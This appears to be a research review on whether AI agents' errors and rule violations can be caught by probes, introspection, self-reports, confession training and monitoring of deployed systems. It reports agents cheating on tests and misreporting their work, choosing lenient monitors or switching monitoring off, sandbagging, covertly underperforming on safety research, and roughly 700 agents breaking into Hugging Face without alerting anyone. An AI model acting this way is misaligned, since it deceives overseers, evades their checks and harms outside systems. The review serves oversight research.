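Ma and colleagues improved the measures by passing information back from later steps. If *sᵢ* is the original confidence score for step *i*, the adjusted score is

*Qᵢ* = *sᵢ* + *γQᵢ*₊₁,

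where *γ* is at most 1 and sets how much the later steps count. A developer has to wait for the whole solution before calculating this, which gives up the lead time. If the original scores are positive, the formula also favours early steps simply because more steps follow them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from position, which by itself gave an AUROC of about 0.7 in Theron's data.

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV, examines how a model calculates each step. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B in four stages:

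1. They replaced one type of component in every layer with a transcoder, a substitute that does roughly the same calculation using a small number of active "features". Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.
2. For each reasoning step, they drew a graph of which tokens and features influenced which others, and how strongly.
3. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.
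4. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

| | Arithmetic | True/false logic | School word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CRV | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, best other method | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, simple probe | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CRV's false-alarm rate at a 95% hit rate | 37% | 79% | 80% |

CRV was the best method on every task, but the last row shows that it would raise too many false alarms to be usable. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, so if CRV were set to catch 95% of those errors, only about one alarm in 400 would be correct. The simple probe did far worse than the one on Gemma, partly because it had to predict whether a step was correct, which is harder than predicting the model's own verdict.

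The signs of error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on word problems, and one trained on word problems scored 0.46 on logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training a classifier on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy, so a developer would need examples of every kind of error the monitor is supposed to catch.

CRV can also help explain an error. Llama was calculating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding that 5 + 9 = 14, it multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged the step, and Zhao and colleagues traced it to an unusually active multiplication feature. When they switched that feature off, Llama added first and got the right answer, 147. This is only one example, and they consider CRV impractical as a monitor because it requires too much computation.

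### Correctness or the model's opinion

A probe trained on right and wrong answers may learn to detect something else that usually goes with being right, most obviously the model's own assessment of its answer. Suppose a model endorses 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and rejects 25 wrong answers and 5 right ones. A probe that detected only the model's assessment would classify 85 of the 100 answers correctly, but it would be wrong on all 15 that the model had misjudged.

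Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each question, Lu took one right and one wrong answer from the same model, asked the model whether each was correct, and kept the cases where it was confident both times. Lu then used the average difference in the model's internal activity between right and wrong answers to score new answers, without using the model's own judgements of them.

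Lu tested the measure on answers where the model's opinion conflicts with the truth. A measure of correctness should rank right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. When Lu built the measure on mathematics and tested it on film trivia, or the reverse, it tended to rank the wrong answers higher for all four models. The AUROC for matching the model's opinion was between 0.57 and 0.87.

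Lu's result doesn't show how often such conflicts occur, because the test used only confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. It also covers only simple linear measures, and a more elaborate probe might do better. Even so, the result means that a high AUROC on ordinary answers is weak evidence that a probe will detect the errors that the model misses.

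### Inserting a concept

Experiments on introspection test whether a model can report on its own activity. Such reports are hard to check when nobody knows what the activity means, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added activity with a known meaning. To get a pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

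A trial counted as a success if the model said that it noticed a thought and named the concept. The model had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best choice of layer and strength. None of the released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make Opus more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. In failed trials, Opus sometimes denied noticing anything while its wording showed the concept's influence. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

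Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-monitoring. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus's reply where it didn't belong, and when asked about it, Opus called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the activity pattern for "bread" into Opus's processing before that word, Opus accepted the word as intentional. Opus seems to have used its earlier activity to judge whether it had meant to write the word, so the inserted pattern led it to the wrong answer.

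Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The models detected injections much more often than they could name the injected concept. Qwen guessed "apple" in 75% of its wrong answers, whatever the concept was. This suggests that the models detect something unusual without identifying it. Some of the detections may also come from a tendency to answer yes to strange questions. At one setting where Qwen otherwise did well, injections led it to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

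Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how Gemma detects injected patterns. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "No" by default, and a very large number of weaker "evidence carrier" features that respond to injected patterns. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates and the model can answer "Yes". Resetting the gates to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

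The ability seems to come from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. Macar and colleagues tested versions of the open model OLMo saved at successive stages of training. The version that had only learned to predict text, and the next one, which had also learned to imitate good answers, raised many false alarms and couldn't tell injections from normal trials. The first version that could tell them apart had been through direct preference optimisation. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered, but training only on the preferred answers, without the comparison, did not produce the ability.

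Later training can also hide it. Models learn to deny having thoughts, and when the researchers removed the pattern of activity behind refusals, Gemma detected far more injections. These are the main results, with the best layer for each measure in the Qwen and Llama rows:

| Model | Detected | Detected and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
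| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

With refusals removed, only about 8% of Gemma's alarms would be correct if 1% of cases contained an injection. A small trained adjustment worked better. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model generated text denying that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection that faded before the output. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

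### The dispute over privileged access

An accurate self-report is most useful when it contains information that nobody else could have worked out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes the privileged access hypothesis, which is that a model with the right prompting or training can use information about itself that an observer can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

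In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, which was early evidence that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. However, the advantage appeared mainly on simple tasks, and the model may just have been imagining the situation and reporting what it would do. More recently, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reported that frontier models have privileged access to their own ways of responding, though success on one task did not readily carry over to others.

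Some apparent self-knowledge is no more accurate than an outsider's guess. Models can sometimes report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared these reports with guesses by other models that saw only the prompt and the text, and the guesses were just as accurate. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence tended to report a high temperature whatever the setting was.

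Models at first seemed no better than outsiders at predicting their own errors. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a Qwen and a Llama model were trained to predict which questions each of them would get right, and each predicted the other about as well as itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that this was because models tend to find the same questions hard. Pairs of the three small models they tested were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A model can therefore predict another's success by knowing its own.

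They therefore tested probes on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own activity beat the best probe on another model by about 5%. On mathematics, it had no advantage. This makes sense if each model has its own gaps in memory, while any model can judge the difficulty of a calculation from the problem itself. The probes read only the activity produced by the question, so they couldn't detect errors that arose while the model was working on the answer.

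Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to have privileged access to its own states and also to represent facts about them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number got too large could be accurate without representing any such facts. To test whether models were doing more than this, they added trials that pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt, with no injection. Four open models often reported these as injections, which suggests that they were detecting that something was unusual rather than recognizing an injection. The researchers couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

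Of the two requirements, privileged access matters more for monitoring, because a developer could get the same warning from another model if the model lacked such access. A model that could reliably report that something was wrong would be useful even if, like a smoke alarm, it represented nothing about itself.

### What this means for independence

A probe doesn't interpret text, so a good excuse can't mislead it the way it can mislead a reader. But the model processes its own words as it writes, so an excuse it has written can still change the internal activity that the probe measures.

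Shared errors are a bigger problem. If an agent has misunderstood what a function is for, its internal activity will probably reflect the misunderstanding, and a probe may detect only that the agent judges its patch correct. Lu's results suggest that this can happen even when the developer trains the probe on correct labels. A developer can check by testing the probe on wrong answers that the model endorses. If the probe misses most of them, it adds little to asking the model whether its answers are right.

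A signal that a developer can read may not help the model monitor itself. The Qwen model, for example, denied an injection even though it contained evidence of one. If a developer's software reads such a signal and stops the agent, that software is a separate monitor. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use their internal error signal to decide when to backtrack, but they haven't tested this.

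A probe would also lose its value if a model could change its activity to avoid detection. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, had four open models write the same sentence 50 times and gave each model a score after every attempt. The score came from a probe on the model's activity, but the models didn't know what it measured. They showed no consistent ability to raise it. The probes were only 73% accurate on average, so the feedback was noisy. The models might also do better if they knew what the score measured. Lindsey found that Claude models could strengthen their internal representation of a word when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence.

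## Experiments on whether models report their own violations

A probe can find signs of a problem that the model denies, but a developer would rather just ask the agent whether it has broken a rule. The agent can accurately answer "yes" only if it notices what it did (for example, that it changed a test's expected output), recognises that this breaks the rule, and is willing to say so. "Willing" here means only that the agent tends to report what it has registered.

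A low reporting rate doesn't show whether agents fail to notice what they did, fail to recognise it as a violation, or fail to report it. Suppose agents report 16% of their violations. They might notice and recognise all of them but report few. Or they might notice 40%, recognise half of those as violations and report 80% of the ones they recognise, since 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.16. If the agents reported every violation they recognised, the rate would rise to 100% in the first case but only to 20% in the second.

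### What agents know and what they tell the user

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compared agents' reasoning with their final reports. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small coding tasks in the style of *ImpossibleBench*, each with one test that contradicted the task description, and ran seven models 120 times each. Two Claude models never cheated and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs. The other five cheated in 467 of 600 runs, mostly by rewriting their solution to fit the faulty test.

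Two AI judges found that the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict in 97% of the cheating runs. It called the agent's own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in 34%. The final report explained the conflict clearly in 30%, and in 22% it presented the code as following the description. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Called its approach a hack | Explained the conflict clearly | Knew of the conflict but did not disclose it |
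|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 84% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 35% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42% | 29% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 18% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 0% | 82% |

Kimi and Gemini recognised the conflict in every cheating run, so noticing it can't explain the difference between them. Which standard the agents thought applied might explain part of it. Under the instructions, the work would be accepted when all the tests passed, and some agents reasoned that the tests were therefore the real specification. The figures in the first column are minimums for GPT-5.6 and Gemini, because their developers release only summaries of their reasoning.

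Ozer and Nti then told the models that the description took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. No model cheated in 280 further runs, and the models reported the conflict in 279 of them. This shows that the models could report a faulty test, but not whether they would have reported a violation of their own, since none of them cheated.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, provide better evidence that some false reports don't come from ignorance. They gave four open models simulated office tasks in which a single fact decided whether an action was allowed. Some agents acted without permission and then asked for it as if they had not yet acted. When the request was refused, they told the user they had been unable to do the task. Reports were false after 70% of violations followed by such a request and 8% of other violations. Much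 of that difference comes from one model, Muse, whose reports were false about 70% of the time either way. Comparing violations by the same model on the same kind of task reduced the ratio between the two rates to 2.8.

The researchers also showed agents the true log of their actions just before they wrote their reports. After a late request, this lowered the rate of false reports only from 80% to 71%. If the agents had merely lost track of what they had done, the log should have helped much more.

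### A tool for reporting oneself

In those experiments, the agent disclosed a violation, if at all, in its ordinary report to the user. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, instead gave models a tool for reporting themselves during the task. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6 on 50 cases of each of three kinds of misbehaviour:

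- Sycophancy: a mathematics or science question comes with a hint that may sway the answer.
- Reward hacking: the hint looks like a leaked answer.
- Bias: the user asks for advice, and stored notes reveal something such as the user's age.

The model had one tool to open a channel to an AI monitor, another to open a channel to a human, and a matching tool to close each. To open a channel, the model had to state the type of misbehaviour and its severity, quote the evidence, and explain its choice of monitor. In a second version, the model could choose between the AI and a junior, senior or lead human monitor. GPT-5 read each full session and decided whether a report was warranted.

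When reporting was optional, models made an average of about 16 reports for every 100 cases that warranted one. This rose to about 87 when the instructions required the model to use at least one tool, and to 147 when they tied the model's evaluation to doing so. The count can exceed 100 only if it includes reports on cases that GPT-5 had cleared, or several reports on one case, so these figures don't measure the share of warranted cases that were reported. Nearly all the extra reports were about misbehaviour that the models rated as minor.

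Across all the conditions, models reported 478 cases that GPT-5 rated medium or high in severity, but they labelled 474 of these low. Golchin and Wetter also say that models never reported high-severity misbehaviour, which is true only of the labels the models chose. A monitor that used these labels to deal with the most severe reports first would have left those 474 cases until last.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models are unwilling to be monitored. They argue that all four are good at using tools, so a lack of reports can't reflect a lack of ability. But a model can be good at using tools and still follow a hint without noticing the hint's influence. Under the tool's description, models should report what they "noticed" themselves doing, so such a model would have nothing to report.

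Models could also have chosen the low severity labels because they failed to notice the hint's influence. In this experiment, "low" means that the misbehaviour did not affect the output, and "high" means that it materially shaped the output. A model that saw the hint but judged that it had solved the problem by itself would be reporting honestly if it chose "low", but a model playing down its misbehaviour would choose the same label.

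The effect of pressure is also ambiguous. A model that knew which cases were serious but was reluctant to report them might have reported them accurately under pressure. Instead, these models mostly produced more reports labelled minor, as a model that couldn't tell the cases apart would. When Kimi and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported a violation, they identified the type correctly every time for sycophancy and about 95–99% of the time for reward hacking. That suggests some recognition, but the wording of the hint could have revealed the type.

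For bias, the models and GPT-5 applied different standards. The reporting tool covers advice that shifts because of a personal attribute "in a way not justified by task-relevant content". GPT-5's instructions count any advice that the attribute changed. A model that suggests cautious investments to someone because they are 68 could violate GPT-5's standard but not the reporting tool's. This may partly explain why the gap between the models' severity ratings and GPT-5's was largest for bias.

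GPT-5's verdicts serve as the ground truth throughout, so any false alarm by GPT-5 counts as a violation that the model should have reported. GPT-5's instructions make some false alarms likely. For example, GPT-5 must assume that a model used the hint if the answer matches the hint and the model wrote no reasoning.

Models' choice of monitor looks more like evasion. Most preferred the AI monitor to the human one, and among human monitors they often chose the junior, rarely the senior and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter infer that models pick whichever monitor seems most lenient. They reject the models' stated reason, efficiency, because the tool descriptions don't mention it. But a model can take into account, without being told, that people's time is expensive and that senior people's time costs more. Cost and leniency predict the same order of preference, and a model that classes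 its violation as minor has good reason to choose the cheapest reviewer.

In a final version, the first two calls to the model's chosen tool failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then made no attempt except to turn monitoring off in 47% of runs with two monitors, and gpt-oss-120b did the same in 20–24% of runs across both versions. The other two models did so in at most 3%. However, any tool call satisfied the instruction, including one that closed a channel. A model that saw nothing to report had to either accuse itself or turn off a monitor.

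The experiment shows that developers shouldn't rely on these models to report themselves, but it doesn't show why the models fail to do so. Asking each model afterwards whether the hint changed its answer could help distinguish between the explanations.

### Confession training

If a model knows about a violation but doesn't report it, training might change that. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in December 2025 with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

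1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message then asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, says whether it met each one and notes anything it was unsure about.
3. A separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness.
4. That score trains only the confession. Nothing the model admits can raise or lower the reward for its answer.

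Separate rewards matter because admitting a violation would otherwise reduce the model's reward for its answer. Suppose a model has cheated on a coding task and earned 1 point for its answer. The confession judge awards another point to 90% of honest admissions and 50% of false denials. With separate rewards, admitting the cheating earns 1.9 points on average and denying it earns 1.5. If an admission cancelled the reward for the answer, admitting would earn only 0.9 points on average, and training would favour denial.

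Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* to explain why the confession judge doesn't have to be perfect. A hard problem may be almost impossible to solve, but a model that cheated on it can easily show how, and the judge then has to verify only that one claim. Honesty is therefore the better strategy for the model as long as the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

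In one experiment, researchers trained a model's answers and confessions against the same weak judge. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge missed more and more violations. Over the same period, the confessions became more honest, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures to comply.

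OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, including scheming, cheating and made-up facts. A false negative is a case where the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess. Because the rate is a share of all cases, the share of violations missed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so half the time and 22% if it did so a fifth of the time.

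Results also varied with the type of violation. After a later, improved round of training, the model clearly named the violation more often in most tests, and less often said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. The exception was sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. In that test, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Many of the apparent failures were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit.

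Almost all the missed violations in the original study occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its mistake. An incentive to be honest can't correct these shared errors. The training doesn't need correct labels, because the judge rewards a well-supported account of what the model believes it did. That makes the method easy to use on many tasks, but it also means that the training mainly affects the model's willingness to report violations.

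A confession can also miss a violation that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues expect a chain of thought to be better at revealing such violations. A monitor often did worse at detecting the influence of hints when they gave it the confession instead of the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some tests. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, which would be useful if written reasoning becomes less informative.

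Confession training rewards the confession separately from the task, but it updates the same weights the model uses for the task, so it could affect the model's other behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an adapter to report honestly. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer turns off while the model does its task.

### Training a model to disclose a hidden objective

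Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that training a model to admit small mistakes can make it reveal much larger secrets. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a factual question and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret second objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside email address, and told it not to reveal the objective. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. The trained model's F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

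Two variations suggest that the training changed the model's willingness to report rather than its knowledge. In the first, the training conversations supplied the wrong answers, so the model learned only to admit them, and most of the effect disappeared. The second used difficult questions on which the model was confidently wrong. Training it to give the correct verdict on those answers had little effect on disclosure, but training it to say what it believed restored much of the effect, even though those statements were false.

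The model was reporting its instructions, whether or not it had carried them out. An objective acquired in training might be harder to disclose, because the model may be unable to put it into words. The training also made the model less obedient in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, it followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%.

Li and colleagues also had the trained model answer questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had done. It detected hidden objectives slightly less well than before and recovered fewer details, but still did far better than the original model. A model can therefore report hidden objectives in work it didn't do itself, and much of what the trained model disclosed must have been in the transcript.

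### Models that describe their own bad training

A model that has learned bad behaviour from examples, without a written objective, can sometimes still describe that behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

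At each stage, the models rated themselves without seeing any of their own answers, and a judge scored the worst of ten answers to each test question. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is most harmful:

| Training | Judge's score | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

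The two scores were strongly correlated (0.79) across 15 models, including the originals. But as the second row shows, retraining on correct trivia improved the models' self-ratings much more than their behaviour, so a developer who checked only the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a sharper split among versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. They asked each model whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the well-behaved one, even though the legal and security models were among the most harmful.

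When asked to pick out its own answers from pairs, the insecure-code model chose its harmless ones 97% of the time and its harmful ones only 14% of the time. This appears to conflict with the GPT-4.1 result for insecure code, but part of the difference may come from the question, because a forced choice between two extremes hides a partial shift. The three Qwen models that called themselves well behaved scored 0.28–0.41 on the kind of rating scale that Vaugrante and colleagues used, up from 0.04 before training. The GPT-4.1 code models averaged 0.36.

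A model may describe itself accurately without having examined itself. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model trained to give malicious advice may learn to play a malicious character, and such a character would naturally call itself misaligned. A developer could still treat that description as a warning about the model's general tendencies, but it wouldn't show whether the model had noticed a particular violation.

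### Reports before, during and after the act

A report made before the act would give the most warning, but what models say in advance can be a poor predictor of what they do. Before the coding tasks, Ozer and Nti gave the same models 200 hypothetical dilemmas each about taking shortcuts at work. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut every time, then cheated in 86% of its coding runs. Across all seven models and three levels of pressure, stated willingness to take shortcuts was almost uncorrelated with cheating (0.08). The dilemmas did not describe the coding tasks, so a more specific question might predict cheating better. *Looking Inward* found that models trained to predict their own behaviour gave calibrated predictions, and adjusted them after further training changed that behaviour.

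Asking a model to assess an answer after writing it, rather than before, doesn't always help much. Weckauff and colleagues had models predict how harmful a judge would find their next answer, then rate the answer after writing it. The ratings were only slightly more accurate than the predictions.

What an agent says just before acting can reveal a violation it doesn't admit. Fayyazi and colleagues examined customer-service conversations by four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents made 227 changes that broke company policy. In 26% of these cases, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. The agents made no such statements before the 667 permitted changes. A program that checked such statements against the booking record could stop some violations with very few false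 alarms.

An agent may have all the information it needs to report a violation while it is still working on a task. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put 12 open models in simulated workplaces where finishing the task meant breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document and the system urged the agent to finish, the models broke it in 43.6% of runs. In 98.3% of those violations, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Yet the final reports often left out the violation. A separate monitor that read the reasoning could have compared the rule with the next action, without needing the agent to report anything.

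Training may make models' reports of violations in progress more dependable. Golchin and Wetter describe work by Bruce Lee and colleagues, who trained agents to call a reporting tool when they schemed. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. But an early report still needs a response. The tools in Golchin and Wetter's own experiment only made the session visible to a monitor and did not stop the model from working.

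A model confesses after it has answered, but this can still be early enough to prevent harm. For example, before a programmer accepts a patch, the coding agent may admit that it changed a test.

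## Monitoring records from deployed systems

In a laboratory test, researchers usually know which actions are bad, so they can count the ones a monitor misses. Records from deployed systems come from real work, where bad actions occur at their natural rate, and they include failures nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. Its pre-deployment tests had captured none of these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

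These records don't show how many bad sessions the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms in a million sessions and 60 are right. Its precision is 60%, but its hit rate is unknown. Reviewers then read 3,000 random sessions that raised no alarm and find nothing wrong. Even so, as many as one in 1,000 unflagged sessions could be bad (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 1,000 missed cases, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 6% to 100%.

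Users can supply some of the missing information. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a reasoning model examines users' responses to find and diagnose cases where a model did something wrong. A user's annoyance is evidence from outside the model, but it covers only the failures that users notice.

### Layers of monitoring inside OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents used the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read the agents' actions and reasoning, then sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor read each session after it had ended, so it could not stop anything the agent did in that session.

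*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, OpenAI's October 2026 account, describes a system with more stages, which probably differ in how independent they are of the monitored agent. The first stage uses probes, which read the agent's internal activity and so may miss a mistake that the agent believes is correct. The next is a separate reviewer model, but a reviewer from the same company probably has much of the same training and may have learned the same idea of what is acceptable. The investigating agent and the automated investigation are more independent if they look for evidence beyond the monitored agent's account, as they can in principle. The people at the final stage share no weights with the monitored agent, but they depend on the earlier stages to send them the right cases.

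A violation reaches a person only if every stage passes it on, so each added stage causes more violations to be missed. If three stages each pass on 90% of real violations and 10% of good actions, independently of each other, a person sees only 0.1% of good actions but also only 73% of violations. A fourth such stage would lower that to 66%. To catch more violations, a developer has to loosen a stage or add a check that runs alongside the others and can raise an alarm by itself.

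### Permission checks in coding products

Claude Code's auto mode shows this trade-off in a product. The full system raised far fewer false alarms than its first stage alone, but it missed more of the known overeager actions. If the later stage sees only what the first stage flags, Anthropic's figures imply that it dismissed about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct alarms. The 11% figure is rough because Anthropic had few known cases.

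OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a similar mode called auto-review. Before the agent carries out any action that needs elevated permissions, another model reads the action and either blocks it or asks the user. This keeps the agent from judging its own action, which matters given the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found. OpenAI ran auto-review on some of the records from the Hugging Face break-in, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and runs already known to be bad can't show how often the reviewer would interrupt ordinary work.

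Changing the agent's instructions and tools also had a large effect in an OpenAI test of how readily agents attack systems outside their task. With Codex's normal instructions and tools, the attack rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the lighter instructions that OpenAI's researchers use. Codex's instructions tell the agent to stay within bounds, so part of the improvement probably came from stating the standard clearly, before any monitor had to act.

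### Worse work without a warning

A permission check doesn't stop an agent from doing its job badly. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, describes such a case. Staff using GPT-6 Astra for safety research had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

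Astra did not say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the decline. This is hard to detect, perhaps partly because the way OpenAI presented the task caused only about one in 15 of Astra's failures. Astra failed about 90 of 100 items in the safety version, but it would have failed about 84 of them anyway. A monitor that reads one run at a time has to pick out the few extra failures from many more honest ones, even though an invented obstacle can look like a real one.

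Comparing the two versions avoids this problem because nobody has to decide why any particular item failed. However, a developer would need roughly 500 independent items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The developer also has to suspect that the subject of the work matters, and here that suspicion came from people who had used the model.

The drop coincided with ethical doubts in Astra. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. If the doubts caused the drop, this was a failure of response more than of detection, because the model registered a conflict with one of its standards but neither stopped nor told anyone. A person who receives poor results without an explanation may take them as evidence that a line of research doesn't work.

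OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the gap, but it grew during reinforcement learning, so repeating a comparison like this one during training might have revealed the problem before staff relied on the model.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing. Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% ran on a single internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

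In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often recognised that their actions were outside the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another noted the same limit but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. These agents knew the standard and correctly judged that their actions broke it, but went ahead, so in Nelson and Narens's terms they had monitoring without control.

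There were earlier signs too. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from training, it found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the main model. The tasks were another sign. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. As in *ImpossibleBench*, a monitor could have looked for impossible tasks as a warning sign before any agent broke a rule.

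None of the agents told a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting humans or otherwise reporting the activity outside the group. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority. One agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part, but this didn't protect Hugging Face from the other agents.

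None of the 700 attackers alerted a person. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the probability of this outcome would be about 0.1%. This suggests that the chance was close to zero for nearly all of them, as we might expect from copies of one model with the same training in the same situation. The lack of an obvious reporting channel probably contributed, as it seems to have done in *ImpossibleBench*.

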